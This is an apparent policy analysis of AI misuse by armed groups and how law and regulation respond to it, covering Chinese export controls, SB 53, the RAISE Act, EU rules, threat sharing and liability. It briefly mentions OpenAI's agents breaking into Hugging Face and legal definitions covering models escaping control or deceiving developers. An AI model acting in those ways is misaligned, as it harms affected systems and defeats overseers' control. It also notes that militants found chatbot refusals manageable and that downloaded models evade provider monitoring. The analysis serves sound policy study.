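Most of the strongest open-weight models come from China, so Chinese law could affect future releases more than American or European law. On 16 October 2026, Beijing proposed adding 40 technologies to its catalogue of controlled exports, 23 of them in AI. *China adds 40 technologies in AI, biomedicine and PV for export controls* (Global Times, 2026), an article in a state-run newspaper, reports that 14 would be prohibited and 26 restricted. The proposed prohibitions include the core technology of large models trained on key sensitive national data, and of agents that serve national defence or core government affairs.

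The draft covers the overseas deployment of models that contain restricted technology, but not access through a programming interface, according to AsiaOne's *Beijing seeks tighter grip on AI exports amid US rivalry* (2026). It also exempts technology that is already public through open-source releases or published papers. China has little choice about that exemption, because it could not retrieve K3 from everyone who had downloaded it. Under these two exceptions, an armed group could keep using Chinese models as a service or from existing copies.

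China's draft rules offer simplified licensing for open-source exports, which implies that a new model containing restricted technology could need approval before it is first published. If the final rules work that way, Chinese officials could stop a dangerous open release before it happened. They might use that power mainly to keep valuable technology from competitors, since the draft is largely about national security and rivalry with the United States.

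The public could comment on China's draft export controls on AI technology until 15 November, according to China Money Network's *China Proposes New Export Controls on AI Technology* (2026). EconoTimes' *China Drafts Controls on 23 AI Technologies, Separates Service Access* (2026) reports that since 16 October, companies have had to register some transfers in advance. Moonshot nevertheless published K3.1 Pro's weights about three weeks after the draft appeared. The Jamestown Foundation thinks Beijing may later regulate open-weight models by risk tier, which would address misuse more directly.

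### Does any armed group run its own model?

No armed group is publicly known to run a frontier-class model on its own hardware. DeepSeek publishes its models' weights, but the former Boko Haram members who mentioned it did not describe running a model themselves. The Yemeni cell relied on Claude. Tech Against Terrorism found one extremist chatbot in October, but that falls short of an armed group using a private model for its operations.

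Some of the hackers described in the British warning of November 2026 already used open models, so people with their skills can handle the technical difficulty.

The lack of known cases is weak evidence that armed groups don't use downloaded models, because private use leaves little trace. Anthropic discovered the Yemeni cell in its own records, but no company would have had such records if the cell had used a downloaded model. Outsiders would learn of such use only from a defector, an informer or a captured computer.

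Armed groups have also had little need to run downloaded models, because commercial chatbots were better and easier to use, and former Boko Haram members found the refusals manageable. That could change as providers of closed models get better at finding and banning these groups, particularly for the Islamic State, which already worries about anonymity. Investigators who seize a group's computers should look for downloaded models, since no provider will be able to tell them what the group asked.

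## Why is misuse a matter for governments, and what have they required?

Governments have always pursued people who carry out attacks, and since 2024 some have also placed duties on the companies whose models attackers might use. Most of these duties concern planning and reporting. In the United States, they apply only to a short list of extreme harms, which excludes most of what armed groups have reportedly done with AI.

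### The case for public rules

A chatbot company and its customer agree on the terms of a subscription, but the people that customer might attack have no part in the contract, so they can't ask for stricter safeguards or offer to pay for them. If a weak safeguard helps a fighter build a better bomb, these people may die, while the company risks its reputation and a subscription worth perhaps $20 a month. The threat of lawsuits could give the company a reason to consider the victims, but a family in north-east Nigeria has little chance of connecting a bomb to a chat log in California. Someone therefore has to act on the victims' behalf, though this doesn't settle which rules they need.

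Governments already treat some other products this way. In the European Union, shops that sell certain chemicals used in explosives must report suspicious purchases within 24 hours, even though most buyers have ordinary uses for them.

Outsiders also have trouble judging a safeguard. Customers can compare chatbots' prices, but not how often their classifiers miss a request about nerve agents. CSIS's *Toward a Federal Framework*, which compares state, European and voluntary rules up to June 2026, cites a 2025 index in which only three of seven companies reported substantive testing for dangers such as biological or cyber terrorism. Independent testers can find some failures, as GAO did with four chatbots, but they can't see how quickly a company's staff act on an alarm. Companies have good reason to keep some details secret, because a full description of a classifier would help people evade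 it. A public body could review those details in confidence if it had enough skilled staff to understand them.

A company also sees only its own users. Boko Haram's units used six products, and a refusal by one did not alert the providers of the others. A public authority could combine one company's ban on a user with another's suspicions and an intelligence report about that user's contacts abroad. But companies could do much of this through an industry body, so this is a clearer argument for a shared channel than for a regulator. Legislation would help most where privacy or competition law makes companies reluctant to exchange information, or where a company refuses to take part.

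A careful company can also lose customers to its competitors. Suppose strict checks drive away 8% of customers when one company adopts them alone, because those customers can switch, but only 1% when every company does. A common rule would then cut the careful company's loss to an eighth. Nvidia's chief executive, Jensen Huang, told reporters at the White House in September 2026 that there is "no conflict between innovation, technology and safety". Duball's *White House, major AI developers reach 'morally binding' safety commitments* pairs that remark with a New York Times report that OpenAI had ignored staff concerns about security months before its agents broke into Hugging Face. Competition is a persuasive reason for a common rule among companies the rule can reach, but a much weaker one when a foreign developer publishes its weights, since customers who dislike the checks can switch to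 that developer's model.

### The case against

Opponents of stronger rules can point out that nobody has shown how much harm the models have added. In *Closing the Gap*, an article for the research network GNET, Heath (2026) favours such rules but acknowledges that some terrorism scholars consider the risk overstated and terrorists' use of AI mostly experimental. The trials and interviews so far haven't shown that these scholars are wrong. The lack of evidence is a good reason not to ban products or require a licence for every release, but it doesn't justify opposing incident reports, because they would supply some of the missing evidence with little burden on ordinary users.

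Some rules slow innovation more than others. The largest developers already publish safety plans, so requiring them by law adds mostly paperwork. Mandatory outside testing is more expensive, and a company can lose its lead if a rule delays its release. Different rules in every state also add expense without necessarily improving safety. California and New York reduced this problem by exempting smaller companies from most duties and using nearly the same definitions.

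A third objection is that existing criminal law already covers misuse. Murder, bombing and hacking are crimes whatever tools people use, and President Trump's executive order of 2 June 2026 tells the attorney general to prioritise cases against people who use AI to break into computers. At the White House meeting in September, Trump said of people who misuse frontier models, "I believe we are going to nab them." Prosecution may work against a fraudster in Ohio, but the Las Vegas and Palm Springs bombers died in their own attacks, and American police cannot arrest a commander in the Lake Chad basin. Criminal law also doesn't specify what precautions a company should take. Prosecutors can sometimes charge plotters before anyone gets hurt, but this works best when someone has told the police about the plot.

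These objections support having light rules rather than none. California's legislators took roughly that position after Governor Newsom vetoed a more demanding bill in 2024. He called its successor, SB 53, a blueprint for other states, according to the Future of Privacy Forum's *California's SB 53*.

### What California and New York require

The California Legislature's *Senate Bill No. 53* (2025) requires each large frontier developer to write, publish and follow a plan for managing catastrophic risk. The plan must describe how the company decides that a model has become dangerous, how it responds, how it protects unreleased weights and how it uses outside testers. With each new frontier model, the company must publish a summary of its risk assessments and say how far outsiders took part. It must also send the state's Office of Emergency Services regular summaries of the risks from models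 it uses internally.

The statute sets no standard for how well a safeguard has to work. Each company chooses its own thresholds, so it can comply by writing an undemanding plan and following it. The company may not make materially false or misleading statements about its risks, which gives the published plan some value as evidence. It may black out passages to protect trade secrets or public safety, but must keep the full version for five years.

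New York's RAISE Act copies most of this. Its final text, the New York State Senate's *An Act to amend the general business law* (2026), differs mainly in reporting and enforcement.

| | California SB 53 | New York RAISE Act |
|---|---|---|
| Critical safety incident | Report within 15 days of discovery | Report within 72 hours of establishing it or having good reason to believe it |
| Imminent risk of death or serious injury from such an incident | Tell a suitable authority within 24 hours | The same |
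| Maximum penalty | $1 million per violation | $1 million, then $3 million for each later violation |
| Whistleblower protection | Yes | No |
| In force from | 1 January 2026 | 1 January 2027 |

New York also creates an office in its Department of Financial Services that can write further rules. The large developers pay for it. Each large developer must file a statement naming its owners and renew it every two years. Wiley's *New York Finalizes RAISE Act for Frontier AI Models* (2026), a law firm's summary, notes that a company that fails to file or correct that statement can owe $1,000 a day.

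The 24-hour rule applies only to a "critical safety incident", which both laws define as harm from a catastrophic risk, stolen weights or loss of control that leads to death or injury, or a model deceiving its developer in a dangerous way. Describing violence to a chatbot fits none of these, even if the user is planning a massacre. Neither law would have required OpenAI to call the police about the account it banned before the Tumbler Ridge shooting.

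The penalties are small for companies of this size. A developer with revenue of $20 billion a year would take in $1 million about every 26 minutes. Smaller frontier developers have some of the same duties, but the penalty clauses in both laws name only large ones. Violations are also hard to find. *Why SB 53 Would be Inadequate as a Federal Standard* (2025), by the advocacy group Americans for Responsible Innovation, argues that California will have to rely on press reports, whistleblowers and the attorney general's suspicions. Whistleblower protection is therefore one of the more important parts of SB 53, and its absence from New York's law is a weakness.

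### Illinois and Europe

Illinois, which had a frontier AI law by October 2026, has gone further than California and New York on outside checks. According to CSIS's survey, which describes Illinois's SB 315 as recently approved, the bill requires evaluation by a third party. Legislators in both other states considered the same requirement but dropped it, leaving companies to disclose whether they used an outside evaluator.

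In Europe, the AI Act requires the provider of a model with systemic risk to evaluate the model, assess and reduce its risks, report serious incidents and keep it secure. A voluntary Code of Practice sets out the details. Companies that sign the code agree to outside evaluation, unless the model closely resembles one already judged safe or they can't find qualified evaluators. They also agree to report a serious disruption of critical infrastructure within two days, a serious cybersecurity breach within five days, a death within ten days, and other serious harm to health, rights, property or the environment within 15 days.

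European officials also have more power over a company that doesn't comply. Heath considers the EU's AI Office the only body he reviews with real enforcement powers, since it can demand access to a model and impose heavy fines. The Act allows fines of up to 3% of worldwide annual turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher. For the hypothetical company with revenue of $20 billion, the maximum would be $600 million, which is 600 times California's maximum for one violation.

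### Washington's voluntary review

The June 2026 order (Executive Order 14409) instead invites developers to submit powerful models for a review of up to 30 days, but gives officials no power to stop a release. The government and the developer can together choose which trusted partners get early access, so that operators of hospitals, banks or power networks can fix weaknesses before attackers find them.

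A draft from May allowed up to 90 days for the review, while some in the industry wanted 14, according to the lobbying firm BGR (2026). At the long-run pace of 14 points a year on Epoch's index, the best models improve by about 3.5 points in 90 days, 1.2 in 30 and 0.5 in 14. A 30-day wait is therefore a modest commercial cost, particularly if a company uses the time for its own tests. But 30 days is too short for a laboratory trial like Active Site's, and the benchmark used to decide which models qualify covers only hacking.

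Officials finished the detailed framework in August, according to CBS News' *Trump administration finalizes AI framework, official says*. A month later, CBS News' *White House framework for testing AI models remains hidden* reported that the White House had still not published it. Some secrecy about the tests makes sense, but there seems to be less reason to keep the public from knowing what companies have agreed to and what happens when a model does badly.

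The law firm Ropes & Gray (2026) calls the order voluntary in form but notes that it sets up substantial machinery, including the classified benchmarks. Companies may also find it hard to refuse a review, since they have to consider what else officials could do. In June the White House pressed Meta to submit its models for review, as OpenAI, Google and others already did (Hale, 2026, *'We hope to sign the agreement soon'*). Ten days after Trump signed the order, the government used export controls against Fable 5.

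Separate agreements give government testers earlier access to models. The US Center for AI Standards and Innovation has agreements with Anthropic, OpenAI, Google DeepMind, Microsoft and xAI. They focus on national security, including cybersecurity, biosecurity and chemical weapons, according to the law firm Davis Wright Tremaine (2026). Microsoft has a similar agreement with Britain's AI Security Institute, which also tests for criminal misuse. These agreements have produced some of the best public evidence about models' dangerous abilities, but they are voluntary and do not require a company to delay a model that has alarming test results.

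On 30 September, Duball reported that Anthropic, Google, Meta, Nvidia, OpenAI and xAI had signed a further set of commitments at the White House. They promised stronger internal controls, independent audits and a board committee to review progress. Trump called the agreement "morally binding", but nobody announced a means of enforcing it. Much of it concerns models that act against their developers' wishes, so even full compliance might do little to stop a fighter from getting help from a model that works as intended.

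#### Congress

Congress had not replaced these arrangements with a statute. In June, Representatives Jay Obernolte, a Republican, and Lori Trahan, a Democrat, published a draft that would write existing federal programmes into law and override state AI laws for three years (Kelley, *Lawmakers propose AI framework that would preempt state laws for 3 years*, 2026). A safety group complained that the plan did too little about the dangers of advanced AI (Roll Call, *Bipartisan AI draft proposes three-year preemption of state laws*, 2026). By mid-September, members had introduced dozens of AI bills across both chambers (Bullis, *Congress wrestles with AI development. Here are five bills to watch*, 2026). At the end of September, Duball wrote that Congress was at an impasse and that Trump still opposed legislation. Speaker Mike Johnson said that advances in the technology had made an earlier House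 report on AI obsolete.

A single national law would be simpler for companies and could cover developers that no state law covers. But if Congress overrides the state laws before agreeing on its own requirements, companies could stop filing the incident reports that California now requires.

### Does a roadside bomb count?

Suppose fighters ask a frontier model why their roadside bombs keep failing, follow its advice, and kill eight soldiers with the next one. SB 53 covers such a case only if it meets the law's multi-part definition of a catastrophic risk.

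The first part, scale, requires that the developer's model create a foreseeable and material risk of contributing to the death or serious injury of more than 50 people, or to more than $1 billion in property damage, in a single incident. A roadside bomb that kills eight people falls far short. Twenty such bombs would kill 160 people, but in 20 separate incidents. Insurgencies usually do their damage through many small attacks over years.

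The incident must also involve the model doing one of three things: giving expert-level help in making or releasing a chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear (CBRN) weapon; carrying out, without meaningful human supervision, a cyberattack or an act that would be murder, assault, extortion or theft if a human did it; or escaping the control of its developer or user. The roadside bomb does not meet this requirement either, whatever its size, because an ordinary explosive is not a CBRN weapon and the fighters built and placed the bomb themselves.

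| Hypothetical attack | Large enough? | Listed conduct? | Catastrophic risk under SB 53? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Roadside bomb kills 8 | No | No | No |
| Truck bomb kills 200 | Yes | No | No |
| Chemical weapon made with expert-level help kills 200 | Yes | Yes | Yes, unless the information was public |
| Hackers supervise a model that does $2 billion in damage | Yes | Probably not | Probably not |
| A model does the same damage unsupervised | Yes | Yes | Yes |

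The two hacking cases show that the law is partly about models acting without human control. The definition covers an armed group that leaves its model to work alone, but may not cover one that closely controls its model and causes the same loss.

The California Legislature also excluded risks from information that people could already find elsewhere, in much the same form, without such a model. The California Assembly's analysis of the bill lists this among the exemptions legislators added as they narrowed the text. The exemption writes into law a defence that companies usually make. A copied page from a manual would clearly qualify, but a diagnosis of one group's faulty device probably would not, because nobody had published it. The company would be the first to judge whether the exemption applies, and it has an interest in the outcome.

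New York's definition has the same parts, so it leads to the same result. Neither law would cover the car-bomb plans that GAO obtained from two chatbots, no matter how many people the bombs killed.

The European rules could lead to a different result because they count a single death as a serious incident. A provider that learned its model had contributed to the bombing might have to report it within ten days. But the provider is unlikely to learn of the connection unless investigators recover the conversations or its own staff find them.

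### Should the rules cover ordinary attacks?

Heath argues that AI risk frameworks fail to treat terrorism as a category of its own. The European code lists CBRN weapons, cyberattacks, loss of control and harmful manipulation as systemic risks, but not terrorism. America's main voluntary standard for managing AI risk doesn't mention it, and none of OpenAI, Anthropic and Google DeepMind treats it as a separate danger in its risk framework, although OpenAI's lists terrorists among those who might seek CBRN weapons. Czerwinsky and Macdonald similarly complain in an October article for VOX-Pol that much extremist material made with AI falls below the thresholds for moderation or regulation, because the rules are designed to catch obvious slogans, weapons or incitement.

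The roadside bomb supports this complaint, because it resembles the best-documented use of AI by an armed group and the American laws aimed at frontier models do not cover it. Heath has an interest in the remedy he proposes, since he runs a company that works with the results of safety tests and consults for OpenAI and Anthropic, but anyone can check his reading of the frameworks.

Defenders of the narrow definition reply that a regulator with a small staff should focus on harms that society couldn't absorb. Strict safeguards against biological weapons burden few lawful users, whereas a duty to prevent every answer that might assist a bombing would burden many. Police can also intervene at other points in an ordinary attack, such as when the attackers buy materials.

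That reply is convincing about safeguards but much less so about reports, because a company can report a user's deadly attack to the authorities without refusing anyone else's questions. The cases in Tech Against Terrorism's tracker average about two deaths each, and almost none would reach California's threshold. Officials would therefore learn very little about the attacks already happening from a law meant to inform them about emerging dangers. A sensible rule would reserve the strictest safeguards for catastrophic weapons and require reports about any attack in which the provider finds that its model gave substantial help. The number of reports should be manageable, since OpenAI alone already makes about 200 referrals to police in three months.

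### Measures aimed at terrorism

The US House of Representatives has passed the Generative AI Terrorism Risk Assessment Act, but it had not become law by August 2026. According to Heath, it would require the Office of the Director of National Intelligence, in consultation with the Department of Homeland Security, to send Congress an assessment every year for six years. The Act would not require developers to test models or reduce risks. Officials could still use the yearly assessments to combine classified reports with what companies and researchers know, and to track whether groups outside Nigeria are using AI in the same way. The assessments' value would depend on how much the companies chose to share and how much of them the public could read.

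The United Nations Office of Counter-Terrorism has published a guide to AI and the prevention of violent extremism for people who run prevention programmes. It describes how extremists use AI and includes a template for assessing risk, but sets no requirements for developers.

Older laws on terrorist content don't fit chatbots well either. The European Union requires platforms to remove terrorist material within an hour of an official order, which makes sense for a video that thousands of people might see. When a chatbot answers a fighter's question about a captured machine gun, only the fighter sees the answer, and he has already read it by the time an official learns of it.

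#### Sharing threat intelligence

Heath proposes a permanent channel through which AI companies, platforms and governments would collect reports of terrorist use, check them and send the results back to members. It would be modelled on the centres through which banks and power companies share warnings about hackers. He suggests housing it in the Global Internet Forum to Counter Terrorism, which technology companies set up to keep terrorist material off their services. VOX-Pol's article also recommends that AI companies and social media platforms share signals. It notes that the Global Internet Forum started a group for this purpose in early 2026 and that the Frontier Model Forum is another possible venue.

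The forum's existing system shares digital fingerprints of known videos and images. This does not work for conversations about explosives, because the next fighter will word the question differently or ask it in another language. Companies would therefore have to share either descriptions of methods, which are safe to pass on but hard to match automatically, or account details, which are easier to match but identify people.

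Sharing account details also spreads mistakes. If one company wrongly flags a journalist who interviews militants and four others act on the same flag, she may lose access to all five chatbots and never learn where the error began. A shared channel would need a way to correct entries, and each company should review the evidence before it bans anyone. With those protections, the proposal would address the problem of users who move between companies better than any current legal duty does.

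### Who is liable?

In the United States it is a federal crime to knowingly give material support to a designated foreign terrorist organisation. Support includes money, equipment, training, services and expert advice. The foreign contacts who paid for the Boko Haram factions' accounts would be easy to prosecute if prosecutors could reach them. The AI company would be harder to prosecute, because a prosecutor must show that it knew whom it was helping, and a company that serves an anonymous account in Nigeria doesn't know. The case against the company becomes much stronger if its staff identify the user as a fighter and leave the account open.

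This could reward a company for not looking for misuse. Courts sometimes treat deliberate ignorance as knowledge, which limits that advantage, but a company that does little monitoring may still be safer from prosecution than one that monitors carefully and acts slowly on what it finds. A clear duty to investigate warning signs would reduce the incentive to avoid monitoring.

Under sanctions law, the Treasury can impose civil penalties on a company for providing services to a sanctioned group, even if the company didn't know who the customer was. The law's exemption for information may not protect chatbot developers, because the Treasury reads it as covering works that already exist, not ones made to order, and a chatbot writes each answer on request. The risk of a penalty gives companies a reason to check customers' identities and locations, even where no AI law requires it.

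Victims can also sue. In *Twitter v. Taamneh* (2023), the US Supreme Court rejected a claim that social media companies had aided an Islamic State attack by failing to remove the group's accounts. The court found that the companies had treated the group like any other user and were not closely enough connected to the attack. An AI company would cite that decision, but a plaintiff would have a stronger case than in *Taamneh* because a model composes its own answer to the attacker's question, while the platforms had hosted what other people wrote. This is particularly true if the answer was specific to the attack.

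Florida's attorney general is investigating OpenAI over the shooting at Florida State University. To hold the company criminally responsible as an accomplice, prosecutors would ordinarily have to prove that it knew of the crime and meant to assist. A civil case would require less, mainly proof that the company was careless and that this contributed to the deaths. OpenAI's reply that its chatbot's answers were public information would be relevant to both points. British Columbia has a different kind of case over the Tumbler Ridge attack, because OpenAI had reviewed the attacker's account and decided not to call the police.

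The state laws on frontier models give victims little direct help. Only the attorney general can seek SB 53's penalties, and the RAISE Act states that it creates no private right to sue. It also preserves a developer's right to argue that someone else caused the harm. Still, a plaintiff could use a company's published safety plan to show what precautions it promised and whether it took them.

Alex Pascal of Harvard's Berkman Klein Center told NPR that reducing the risks requires "robust legal liability" along with regulation, according to Duball. In the prospectus for its share offering, Anthropic warned investors of "significant and unpredictable legal claims" and said it was unclear which laws apply to harm from chatbots. An advantage of liability is that officials don't have to predict which precautions will work. But a small hosting company could not afford to compensate the victims of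 a mass-casualty attack, and the developer of a downloaded model may be in a country whose courts won't enforce a foreign judgment.
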